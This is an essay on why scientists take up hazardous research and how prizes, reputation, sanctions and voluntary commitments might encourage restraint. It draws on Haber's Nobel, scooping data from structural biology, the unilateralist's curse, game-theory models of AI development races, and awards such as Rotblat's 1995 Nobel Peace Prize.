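# Restraining hazardous research: prizes, reputation and self-regulation

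## Why hazardous research gets done, and what restraint means

Hazardous research is research whose results, materials or accidents could cause large-scale harm. The best-known cases come from nuclear physics and work on dangerous pathogens, and newer ones concern artificial intelligence and mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. Since 1939, when a few physicists tried to keep findings on nuclear fission out of the journals, scientists have occasionally agreed among themselves to hold back such work without waiting for a law. Their careers give them little reason to do so, because a scientist earns credit for being first to a discovery, while the public bears most of the risk if it turns out to be dangerous. Prizes, reputation, funding and the profession's own rules might change these incentives. Their effect depends on what researchers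 gain from hazardous work and what they give up by leaving it alone.

### Hazardous research and dual-use research

Much hazardous research is also dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could use to do harm. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) distinguish two senses of "dual use". The older sense, found in export-control law, covers goods with both peaceful and military applications. In the other sense, a single piece of research carries both a high benefit and a high risk. This second sense is the one that matters for restraint, but taken loosely it is too broad to be useful. A kitchen knife can do good or harm, and nobody blames its maker for a stabbing. Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore consider a stricter test, a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence.

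The definition of dual-use research regarded as most widely accepted is traced to the 2004 Fink Report of the US National Research Council. It covers research that, on present knowledge, could reasonably lead to results that others could divert directly or that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, adopted it in 2007 and identified seven categories of experiment that call for attention, such as work that makes a biological agent more harmful or better able to spread. The definition is not limited to biology, and *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013) has chapters on nanotechnology, neuroscience, crop disease and nuclear science. Applying it requires judging what an experiment "could reasonably lead" to, and the person best placed to judge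 that is usually the one who wants to do the experiment.

Hazardous research and dual-use research overlap but are not the same. An experiment on a pathogen could endanger a city if the pathogen escapes, even if the results are safe to publish. Research that involves no dangerous material may still give a hostile reader information they needed to cause harm.

### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint is a decision not to do or publish work when one could, or to delay or limit it. A laboratory that lacks the money or skill for an experiment therefore shows no restraint in leaving it undone.

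A team that could alter a virus to learn how it spreads can show restraint in several ways. It might drop the idea and study something safer. It might wait for a vaccine or for better rules. It might go ahead under safeguards, such as using a weakened strain in a more secure laboratory. Or it might do the full experiment and leave the details unpublished.

These choices guard against different dangers. Dropping the work removes the risks of accident and misuse, but also loses the benefit. Delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. Safeguards lower the chance of an accident but don't make a dangerous result safe to publish, and withholding the result doesn't keep stored samples from escaping.

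Keeping a solution secret also doesn't fully prevent rivals from benefiting from it. *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) points out that just the news that someone has solved a problem can be valuable to rivals, who then know that the search is worth their money. It cites an estimate that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made a transistor once they knew it was possible.

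### How scientists earn their rewards

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of the reward system of science in 1957. *The reward system of science*, a later restatement of his argument, lists four norms that make up most of the scientific ethos: universalism (judging a claim without regard to who makes it), communism (sharing findings), disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Scientists receive recognition for serving one aim, the "extension of certified knowledge". All four norms derive from that aim, and avoiding harm to outsiders is not among them.

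The main reward follows the priority rule, the convention that credit for a discovery belongs to whoever reports it first. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, considered how rewards for priority fit with the norm of disclosure. Barba Navaretti and colleagues later spelled out the argument for rewarding success rather than effort. Nobody can observe how hard scientists work or what they intend, so if universities paid for effort, a scientist could slack and claim to have worked hard, and no one could refute the claim. Colleagues can check a published success, so scientists are rewarded for success with promotion, grants, prizes, esteem, and their names on effects or theorems. Citations, the references by later authors that committees count when they fill posts, are another reward.

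Runners-up in a scientific race usually get nothing. Once the winner has published, a rival could copy the result and claim to have reached it independently, so nobody can tell how far behind the others were. If scientists were paid only for winning, they would bear all the risk, and few people without private means could afford to compete. Scientists therefore usually get a fixed wage, often for teaching, plus bonuses for being first.

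The rule also encourages scientists to publish, because they can establish a claim to a finding only by disclosing it. But Bell Laboratories kept its transistor secret for about seven months while it worked on patents, even though the inventors had an interest in publishing to secure their scientific priority. Researchers can evidently keep quiet when someone has a reason to pay them to, which in this case was private profit.

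Science gives credit for published results, which makes restraint hard to reward in two ways. First, a scientist who holds back has nothing to show for it, and anyone can say "I could have done it and chose not to", just as anyone can say "I worked very hard". This problem led science to reward results in the first place, and it will trouble every proposal for awards for restraint. Second, credit comes only with publication, so a scientist who makes a discovery but doesn't publish it gets none.

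A discovery earns the same priority whether it is harmless or harmful. Barba Navaretti and colleagues defend free disclosure on the ground that knowledge, once produced, can serve any number of people at no extra cost. That holds for a theorem, but one more user of a method of causing mass death may do great harm, so the case for rewarding disclosure does not extend to such methods. A funder or a journal may still weigh the danger and refuse to fund or publish the work, but that takes a separate rule or judgement.

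### Fritz Haber's Nobel Prize

The career of the German chemist Fritz Haber shows how little a scientist's credit can depend on the harm his work does. Haber found a practical way to combine nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia, the base for artificial fertiliser. During the First World War, Germany used the same ammonia to make nitric acid for explosives when imports of saltpetre ran short, according to Susanne Kiewitz's *Haber, Fritz* (2017) in 1914-1918-online. This made the process a textbook case of dual use, but Haber also worked on weapons directly. Friedrich and James, in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, call him the driving force behind Germany's centrally directed development of chemical weapons. After the chlorine attack at Ypres on 22 April 1915, he turned his research institute over to this work. By the end of the war, Kiewitz writes, almost 30 per cent of German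 shells contained gas.

Haber expected a trial and, according to *Nobel Prizes and New Technologies*, destroyed sensitive papers, grew a beard and travelled to Switzerland in disguise. Instead, in 1919, he was awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1918. *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1918* explains that the committee had held the prize over because it found no nomination in 1918 that met the terms of Nobel's will. At the ceremony in June 1920, the president of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Ekstrand (1920), in *Award ceremony speech*, praised the ammonia process as "of the greatest benefit to mankind" but did not mention gas.

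Haber's Nobel Prize caused "great consternation", according to the Science History Institute's *Fritz Haber*. The Taipei Times (2015) still ranked it among the most contested Nobels, because the jury must have known of Haber's part in the gas attacks. Ertl (2017), a chemist at the Berlin institute that now bears Haber's name, defended the award. He argued that no one deserved it more by the standard of Nobel's will, because about a third of the world's present population would starve without synthetic ammonia.

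That is a fair defence of the ammonia prize, and the academy did not honour the gas. Two chemists had nominated Haber before the war, in 1912 and 1913, but seven of the ten entries under *Fritz Haber* in the Nobel archive's list of nominations date from 1916 or later, when his weapons were already in use. The people who nominated him then evidently did not think the harm cancelled the credit. He was not an outcast for long either. Bunsen-Magazin's *Haber at 150* (2019) describes the outrage over Ypres as brief, since the Allies were using gas themselves within months, and by the 1920s Haber was acting as an ambassador for German science abroad. The case is limited as evidence because Haber made weapons for an army at war, and a wish to publish first had little to do with it. His prize is much better evidence of how science gives out credit than of why he did the work.

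### A simple model of the choice

The incentives fit into one line, the choice inequality. A researcher takes up a hazardous project when

qV − dS > A + rR

V is the credit for the discovery and q is the chance of being first, so qV is the project's average value to a researcher who gets nothing for coming second. S is the sanction, meaning any penalty others impose for breaking a norm or rule, from lost esteem to lost funding or prosecution, and d is the chance that they notice the breach. A is the value of the best safe project the researcher could do instead. R is any reward for restraint, and r is the chance that someone notices the restraint and rewards it. The fixed wage drops out because the researcher receives it either way.

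Suppose the discovery is worth 100 units of credit and the researcher has an even chance of being first, so V = 100 and q = 0.5. The best safe project is worth 40, and there is no sanction for going ahead or reward for holding back. The researcher chooses the hazardous project because its expected value is 50. Some mechanism must make up the difference of 10 before restraint becomes the better choice.

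The inequality doesn't include public harm, so the comparison would still be 50 against 40 whether the expected damage was trivial or a pandemic.

The model is a sketch and its numbers are only illustrative. Its most obvious omission is conscience, which can be added by subtracting cH from the left side, where H is the harm the researcher expects and c is the weight he gives to it. If he expects 1,000 units of harm, a weight of one per cent is enough to stop him, but if he expects 100, it takes ten per cent. Whether conscience stops him therefore depends as much on his estimate of the danger as on his decency, and a decent person who expects little harm may go ahead.

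The model also assumes that an even chance of 100 is worth exactly 50 to the researcher. Barba Navaretti and colleagues treat scientists as risk-averse, like most people. For a risk-averse researcher, the gamble's advantage over a safe 40 is smaller than 10 or absent, and some might prefer the safe 40.

Timing makes a larger difference than either refinement. On these figures, a researcher who gives up the hazardous project before starting it loses 10. Once the experiment has succeeded and nobody else has published, the researcher is almost certain to be first and can no longer choose the safe project instead, so withholding the result means losing nearly the whole 100, about ten times as much.

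Each mechanism for encouraging restraint works on particular terms:

| Mechanism | Term it changes | A change that would close the gap by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Awards for restraint | r and R | A one-in-five chance of a reward worth 50 |
| Prizes and grants for safer work | A | From 40 to 50 |
| Disapproval by colleagues | d and S | A one-in-four chance of a loss worth 40 |
| Codes and review committees with penalties | d and S | A one-in-ten chance of a loss worth 100 |
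| A funding pause (a funder or government suspends money for the work) | q | From 0.5 to 0.4 |
| Refusal to honour hazardous discoveries | V | From 100 to 80 |

Raising S gives people a reason to hide what they do, which lowers d. Barba Navaretti and colleagues retell a Roman story about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius a piece of unbreakable glass, hoping for a great reward. After making sure that nobody else knew the secret, Tiberius had him beheaded so that gold would not lose its value. The next inventor would presumably have kept such a discovery secret. Haber's case is the reverse. Everyone knew what he had done, so d was close to 1, but S was small because his standing among scientists survived.

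Two further mechanisms don't fit the table well. Arrangements that let scientists withhold a dangerous result and still receive credit for it reduce what scientists lose by keeping quiet, but they don't discourage anyone from starting the work and can even make starting more attractive. A voluntary moratorium, which researchers agree among themselves and which has no legal force, raises d and S, because colleagues who have given up the work will watch for breaches and resent them. It also raises q for anyone who carries on. If every rival keeps the agreement, the one laboratory that breaks it is almost certain to be first, and a project that was worth 50 is now worth nearly 100.

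## Why one scientist's restraint may not be enough

If one laboratory drops a dangerous experiment, another may still do it. The laboratory that held back has then given up the credit without preventing the harm. How often this happens depends on how many rivals are working on the same problem and how much they gain by coming first.

### What it costs to come second

Models of scientific races usually assume that the winner takes all the credit. The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested that assumption in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field suits this test because two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer. Journals also require scientists to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The structure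 usually stays hidden for two to six months before its release. If a second team uploads its own version in that time, the two teams must have finished independently, and the release dates show who won.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. Since both teams had finished the work, the difference in what happened to them afterwards measures the reward for being first, provided that the winners weren't better scientists. The teams' experience and standing did little to predict who won, which supports that assumption. The losing team's paper was 2.6 per cent less likely to be published and nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and it drew 21 per cent fewer citations. Most of the difference in citations came from the journal in which each paper appeared, and once Hill and Stein allowed for that, it fell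 to 4 per cent. Scientists who lost a race also received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices 34 per cent fewer.

Scientists expect much worse. In a survey, 822 structural biologists put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, while the rate in the archive was 3 per cent. They also expected the loser to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner.

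Fear of losing also makes scientists hurry, as Hill and Stein found in *Race to the Bottom* (2025). They measured the promise of each protein structure by predicting its citations from what was already known about the protein. Scientists were 60 per cent more likely to race for structures at the 90th percentile of promise than for those at the 10th. Teams finished the more promising structures over two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among federally funded groups that map many proteins and care less about publishing first, so competition probably explains much of it. The quality scores measure how well a structure fits the experimental data, not laboratory safety. But in a survey experiment across several fields, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive also reported fewer quality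 checks, and safety checks would probably suffer too.

Some journals now consider a paper for a limited time after a rival has published the same result. According to Lab Manager's *how to foster innovation in science*, a model by Leonid Tiokhin and his colleagues suggests that this policy reduces the temptation to rush, though Tiokhin warns that it is "no panacea". Under such a policy, a laboratory that wants to wait for better safeguards has less to lose if a rival publishes first.

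### How rivals' restraint raises the temptation

Each laboratory that holds back makes it harder for the next one to do the same, because the remaining researchers have a better chance of being first. In the example for the choice inequality, a penalty or reward worth 10 closed the gap between the hazardous project and the safe one. If most rivals drop the work and a researcher's chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the hazardous project is worth 90 and the gap grows to 50. If colleagues have a one-in-four chance of noticing the work, the penalty needed to close the gap then rises from 40 to 200.

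These figures give the runner-up nothing. If second place is worth L, the project is worth qV + (1 − q)L. Taking citations as the measure of credit, L is 79 on Hill and Stein's data and 41 on scientists' own expectations:

| Value of second place | Gap when q = 0.5 | Gap when q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50 |
| 41, as scientists expect | 31 | 54 |
| 79, as the citations show | 50 | 58 |

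On the measured citations, rivals' restraint adds little to the temptation, but only because the project was already so tempting. Scientists act on what they believe, so the middle row is probably the best guide to their behaviour. Structural biology may also be unusual, because a second experimental structure is useful as confirmation, while a second proof of a theorem may be worth much less.

### The unilateralist's curse

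Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that one scientist's restraint may not be enough even if every scientist cares only about the common good. Suppose several laboratories could each do an experiment that would do more harm than good. Each estimates the experiment's value with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Even if the estimates are right on average, the experiment will be done if one laboratory underrates the danger badly enough. The more laboratories there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the true value. The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and pays too much.

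If each laboratory goes ahead with probability p, it holds back with probability 1 − p. When n laboratories decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent probability of doing the experiment, the probability that at least one does it is 64 per cent. If one laboratory renounces the experiment for good, the figure falls only to 62 per cent. All twenty would have to cut their probability to about half a per cent to bring the figure down to 10 per cent.

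The formula holds only if the laboratories err independently. In practice they read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always reached the same verdict, the chance would be 5 per cent however many laboratories there were. Real cases presumably fall between these two extremes.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. First, laboratories can share their data and reasoning, although sharing dangerous findings may itself be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Second, if they can't confer, each can discount its own optimism. A scientist inclined to go ahead should ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the experiment and declined, because her decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one worked example, where errors in estimating the experiment's value have a standard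 deviation of 1, a laboratory on its own should act on any positive estimate, each of two laboratories should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should wait for an estimate above 1. Third, scientists can form their own judgments but leave the decision to the group, through law, custom or a vote. In a simulation with five agents, majority voting came close to the best possible result.

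The advice to discount one's own optimism applies directly to a researcher whose rivals have all dropped out. In the choice inequality, the only effect of their withdrawal is to improve the researcher's chance of winning, but it may also be evidence that they saw a danger the researcher has missed.

Deferring to the group can also suppress good work. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Galileo and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people who want caution should point to specific harms instead of a general rule of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more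 memorable than failed ones. They add that scholars in earlier centuries may have been too deferential, in which case the curse pushed them in a useful direction. Science now honours originality, so there may no longer be excess deference for the curse to offset.

A narrower version of the principle avoids most of the objection. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions often limit the curse already. A researcher who overrates a possible malaria drug does little harm, because later testing is meant to catch its side effects. Armstrong would apply the principle mainly to small chances of enormous harm, to poorly regulated areas and to new technologies. One of his examples is gain-of-function research on influenza, which gives the virus new or stronger properties. Unlike an error by Galileo, an error in this work could start an epidemic. When critics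 challenged the work, he writes, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, safeguards designed for ordinary research.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

A scientist may conclude that holding back from an experiment achieves nothing if somebody else is almost certain to do it. In structural biology, that premise is usually false in the short run. Few projects had a rival about to publish, and even for the most promising proteins, Hill and Stein's figures imply a race in only about one case in ten. But the figures include only teams that had finished before either result came out, so they leave out rivals who were a year behind or would have started later.

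The value of one scientist's restraint depends on how soon someone else would do the experiment, which could be next month or in twenty years. Suppose that each of the other laboratories able to do it has a 5 per cent chance of doing it in any given year. The chance that nobody has done it after two years is 14 per cent if there are nineteen such laboratories and 81 per cent if there are two. A scientist who holds back to give vaccine developers two more years will probably fail in the first case and succeed in the second. The argument that one scientist's restraint is not enough therefore holds best where many laboratories have the skill and money, the next step is obvious, and nothing useful would happen during the delay. It is much weaker where the work is expensive or depends on an unusual idea.

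Even if a scientist is right that rivals will do the same work, that doesn't excuse the risk of an accident, because a dangerous strain made in two laboratories can escape from either. The argument that rivals will do it anyway is a better defence of publishing a method, since a second description may add little to the danger.

Scientists can also be wrong about what their rivals will do. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. As Bostrom and colleagues tell it, he correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build one, after concluding that he had overestimated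 the German threat. The structural biologists who overestimated their chance of being beaten by a factor of nine made the same kind of mistake, and a scientist who wants to go ahead has an obvious motive to overestimate the competition.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

If every laboratory goes ahead only because it expects the others to, that expectation is self-fulfilling. Reassurance would help in an assurance game, where each laboratory would stop if it were sure that the others would. It would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped.

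The researcher in the earlier example will go ahead whether or not his rivals stop, because the hazardous project is worth 50 to him if they carry on and 90 if they stop, while the safe one is worth 40. If his rivals are in the same position and all of them would be better off stopping together, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Conscience can turn it into an assurance game. Suppose the researcher expects 1,000 units of harm and gives them a weight of 6 per cent, so that he subtracts 60 from the project's value when he considers himself responsible for the harm. If his rivals carry on, he tells himself that the harm will happen anyway, subtracts nothing and goes ahead, since 50 is still more than 40. If they stop, the harm depends on him alone, so the project is worth only 90 − 60 = 30 and he prefers the safe one.

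In an assurance game, trustworthy news that rivals have stopped may be enough to persuade a scientist to stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same news makes matters worse, because anyone tempted to continue learns that they would have no competition. Only a penalty or reward large enough to make stopping the better choice will work in that case.

### Rewards and punishments in a technology race

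*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models penalties and rewards in a race between technology developers. Two teams compete over a series of rounds for a large prize. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skips them and moves faster. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that tie share it. A team that wins or ties after skipping precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. The teams belong to a population of 100 whose members tend to copy whoever is doing best.

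Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast. If doing so carries a risk of disaster below 33 per cent, the teams are better off when they all skip precautions, and they do. If the risk is above 78 per cent, they are better off taking precautions, and this behaviour spreads. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off taking precautions, but skipping them becomes the norm.

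Han and colleagues treat this middle zone as a single dilemma, but their payoffs produce both of the games described above. The table sets a team's payoff at 1 when every team in the race acts safely, and it leaves out the small sums that teams earn during the race.

| Behaviour | Payoff at 50% risk | Payoff at 70% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams safe | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 1.5 | 0.9 |
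| Both teams unsafe | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 |

At 50 per cent risk, a team does better by acting unsafely when its rival is safe, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67 per cent, a team does better by matching a safe rival, and the race becomes an assurance game. Unsafe behaviour still spreads at 70 per cent because a safe team gets nothing if its rival turns out to be unsafe, while an unsafe team gets at least 0.45 whatever its rival does.

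Han and colleagues then allowed safe teams to intervene. A punisher slows down a rival that has just skipped precautions, and a rewarder speeds up one that has just taken them. Either action also slows the team that takes it. In real life, a punisher might report misconduct or refuse to collaborate, and a rewarder might share knowledge or staff.

In the middle zone, punishment generally worked better than rewards. It could reduce unsafe behaviour even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target, because speed is the only advantage an unsafe team has. Rewards did better only when giving them set a team back substantially but helped the recipient much more. Few teams gave rewards, since a safe team does better by accepting them and giving none. At low risk, however, strong punishment suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the teams as a whole, while rewards did not. Han and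 colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better once it is known to be high.

That advice doesn't transfer directly to hazardous research. In the model, a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk, and the collective good is the racing teams' total earnings. If a dangerous pathogen escaped, most of the victims would be outsiders. Counting them would shrink the range of conditions in which risk-taking is best for everyone, and so reduce the damage that punishment can do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also objects that existing models of AI development mostly assume winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting. The citation evidence suggests that science is not a winner-takes-all race, even if scientists fear that it is.

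Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way to punish recklessness without discouraging useful risks. Teams may pledge to be safe, and only those that break the pledge face punishment, from the other team or from an outside body. A pledge binds only if both teams make it. If one refuses, the other usually skips precautions too, so refusing doesn't give a team a careful rival to exploit. In the model, this improved safety in the middle zone more than punishment alone did, and it left teams free to take worthwhile risks. The freedom to refuse is a serious weakness when a single experiment can do the harm, because one laboratory in twenty that never signs could still run that experiment.

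In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar race in pairs, with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They expected higher risk to make people more careful, but found no difference between 60 and 90 per cent. Participants' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move. People were more likely to play unsafe after a rival had done so, and more likely to switch to safe play after a rival had played safe. Falling behind also seemed to make them less careful, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. These patterns come from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated. They suggest that many people would follow a careful rival, as players in an assurance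 game should. But when Han and colleagues added teams that behave this way to their 2020 model, the race became no safer.

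## Prizes for restraint: how they would work and where they fail

In the models of technology races, teams reward each other for being careful. Outsiders already reward scientists with prizes, and a foundation could give one to a researcher who had dropped a dangerous experiment. This would be a recognition prize, which is given for something already done. In the choice inequality, it would raise R, the value of a reward for restraint, and r, the chance of getting it.

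### How a prize would work

A foundation that sets up a yearly prize for researchers who give up hazardous work must first decide who is eligible. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) accepts nominations of organisations and living people from any country for its Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility. A prize for restraint would need a narrower rule, because almost everyone refrains from altering viruses. Candidates would have to show that they had the skill, money and permission to do the work and would probably have done it.

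The rules must also specify whether a researcher can qualify by dropping a project, delaying it, adding safeguards or withholding the results. If the prize covered only withheld results, it would go only to people who had already made the dangerous discovery. Rewarding people who dropped a project early would do more to prevent accidents, but the judges would have less evidence to assess.

Judges then have to hear about the act, usually from a nominator. The Future of Life Institute pays $3,000 to anyone who nominates a winner of its *Future of Life Award*, which honours people who received little recognition at the time for great services to the world. AAAS lets people nominate themselves if they supply at least two letters of support. Retraction Watch's *The Ctrl-Z Award*, for scientists who correct or retract their own published work, does not allow self-nomination. Nominators for both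 the AAAS and Ctrl-Z awards need the candidate's consent. Consent would matter even more in a prize for restraint, because candidates may not want anyone to know what they could have done.

Finally, the foundation announces the winner and its reasons. The winner has already held back without the prize, so any good the prize does comes from other researchers reading the announcement and choosing differently about their own experiments.

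### What a rare prize can change

Other researchers may hold back because they hope to win a prize. In the running example, the hazardous project is worth 10 more than the safe one. With a 1 per cent chance of winning, R must exceed 1,000, or ten times the credit for the discovery, to close that gap. If most rivals have dropped out and the gap has grown to 50, R must exceed 5,000. For a researcher who already has the result and would lose nearly 100 by withholding it, the threshold is almost 10,000.

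Delay raises these figures further. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a prize awarded fifty years later is worth less than a quarter of an immediate one, so the 1,000 becomes about 4,400. A 1 per cent chance of the Future of Life Award's $50,000 is worth $500. That 1 per cent is probably too high, since the Future of Life Institute honoured only 24 people between 2017 and 2024, none of them for giving up a line of research.

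A prize also gives its winner status, which need not cost much. According to Popkin's *Prizes Are Not Always a Win for Science*, the American Physical Society pays out about $470,500 a year across 78 prizes and awards, or roughly $6,000 each, though a few newer prizes from philanthropists reach $3 million. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported in a quick study of prizes for AI safety that prestige is only weakly correlated with the size of the prize. Respected judges and earlier winners may matter more. However, status, like the cash, goes only to the winner. A medal as famous as a Nobel might be worth 1,000 to some researchers, but their chance of winning it would be far below 1 per cent.

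A prize can do more if the winner uses the status it brings to influence colleagues. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project, used his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture to attack the "ivory tower" view that science is neutral and that scientists may ignore how others apply it. He blamed that attitude for the ingenuity of weapons scientists on both sides of the Cold War.

The third way a prize can work is by signalling what the field admires, which can influence even people who will never win. Suppose the prize leads colleagues to respect anyone who gives up a dangerous project. If there is an even chance that they will notice a researcher doing so, their respect need only be worth 20 to close the gap. It can be worth less if colleagues also disapprove of people who go ahead. For example, an even chance of respect worth 10 and a one-in-ten chance of disapproval worth 50 would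 together close the gap. A rare prize must therefore work mainly through status and norms.

It is uncertain whether a prize for restraint can change norms. An opinion piece in Scientific American argues that prestige influences scientists indirectly but very effectively, because most of them care about their legacy. That is plausible, but the piece doesn't measure the effect. A medal for refusing to do dangerous work might even suggest that refusal is exceptional and that ordinary researchers are expected to go ahead.

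### What existing awards reward

Searches found no established prize for abstaining from hazardous research, though they could have missed a small one. Two Future of Life Awards come close. One went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer whose decision during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 averted a nuclear strike. The other went to the family of Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 waited for more evidence before reporting an apparent American missile attack that proved to be a false alarm. Both men showed restraint, but they were officers making decisions in a crisis, and neither gave up credit for a discovery.

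The institute honoured the third winner, the biologist Matthew Meselson, for his advocacy rather than his research. According to *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (Gronlund, 2019), Meselson learned on a visit to a US weapons laboratory that biological weapons were appealing because they cost less than nuclear ones. He thought it absurd for the United States to make weapons of mass destruction cheaper. His papers reached President Nixon, who renounced biological weapons in 1969, and Meselson then campaigned for the international ban signed in 1972.

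There is a good case for preferring advocates to scientists who quietly drop a project. In the earlier example of twenty laboratories, one laboratory's withdrawal reduced the chance that somebody would do the experiment only from 64 to 62 per cent. Meselson, by contrast, helped to end a whole country's programme. He also left papers that a jury could read, whereas a scientist who quietly drops a project leaves none.

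AAAS gives its award for an action that upheld scientific freedom or responsibility, concerned an important issue and took courage. It also considers the candidate's intellectual contributions where relevant. Past winners include Ronald Jones, who helped to expose an unethical experiment, and Ricardo Galvão, who lost his job over his efforts to protect the Amazon rainforest. AAAS's *About the Award* distinguishes winners who risked their freedom or safety from those honoured for advocacy and leadership. Most of its examples are people who spoke up or took action. The award covers acts that protect public safety, so a scientist who gave up a dangerous project could qualify, but the nominator would have to document something that didn't happen.

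Judges of the Ctrl-Z award have an easier task because a retraction is a public record. The award was new in 2026, and the Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), which runs it, named two winners. Alyssa Smith was a doctoral student looking for a job when she found a fatal error in the code that had collected her data. Her new analysis supported the original findings, but the changes were so large that the paper had to be retracted. Kate Laskowski investigated a collaborator's data, found they were fabricated, and retracted three papers. The judges also commended Pamela Ronald, a plant scientist who had announced at a conference that two influential papers contained errors, before the journals retracted them.

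All three gave up published credit, which makes them better models for restraint than Petrov. But the results they corrected were unreliable, and a hazardous result may well be correct. It is also uncertain how much they sacrificed. Laskowski feared that the retractions would end her career, but her colleagues supported her, and the centre notes that researchers who correct their own work rarely damage their reputations.

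Other awards honour restraint together with scientific achievement. The biochemist Paul Berg received the US National Medal of Science for 1983 for his discoveries and, according to the National Science Foundation's *Paul Berg*, his "deep concern" for the safe use of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The citation in the foundation's *Maxine F Singer* similarly praises his colleague's science and her concern for the scientist's responsibility to society. In 2002 Singer, then president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, wrote in support of Berg's nomination for an award for public advocacy. She recalled that he had once stopped a "scientifically exciting experiment" because it seemed potentially harmful, but most of her letter describes his work with journalists and politicians.

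Another kind of prize rewards safer research. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave the computer scientist Stuart Russell $25,000 for his theoretical work on beneficial AI and his part in founding the field of AI safety, according to Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such a prize raises A, the value of the safe alternative in the choice inequality, and nobody has to prove what they gave up.

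| Award | Sum | What it mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Award | $50,000 per winner | Abstention (Arkhipov, Petrov); advocacy (Meselson) |
| AAAS Award for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility | $5,000 | Advocacy, exposing wrongdoing, public service |
| Ctrl-Z Award | $2,500 per person or team | Correction of one's own work |
| AAAI Award for AI for the Benefit of Humanity, 2025 | $25,000 | Safety research |
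| Nobel Peace Prize, 1995 | About $1 million, shared | Advocacy for disarmament |

*The Petrov Prize for wise decision-making under pressure* proposes a generous prize, open to individuals, teams and institutions, for recent good judgment when the stakes are high. This would come closer to rewarding restraint itself. One reader suggested expanding the Future of Life Award instead, to make it more like a Nobel.

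### Joseph Rotblat and the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

Rotblat is the obvious candidate for an earlier prize for restraint. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he was the only scientist to leave the wartime Los Alamos laboratory for moral reasons. He had joined in February 1944 to help deter a German bomb. In March he was dismayed to hear General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In November his superior, James Chadwick, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

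When Chadwick passed on the request, security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he could easily disprove some of the dates and conversations in the file. The intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

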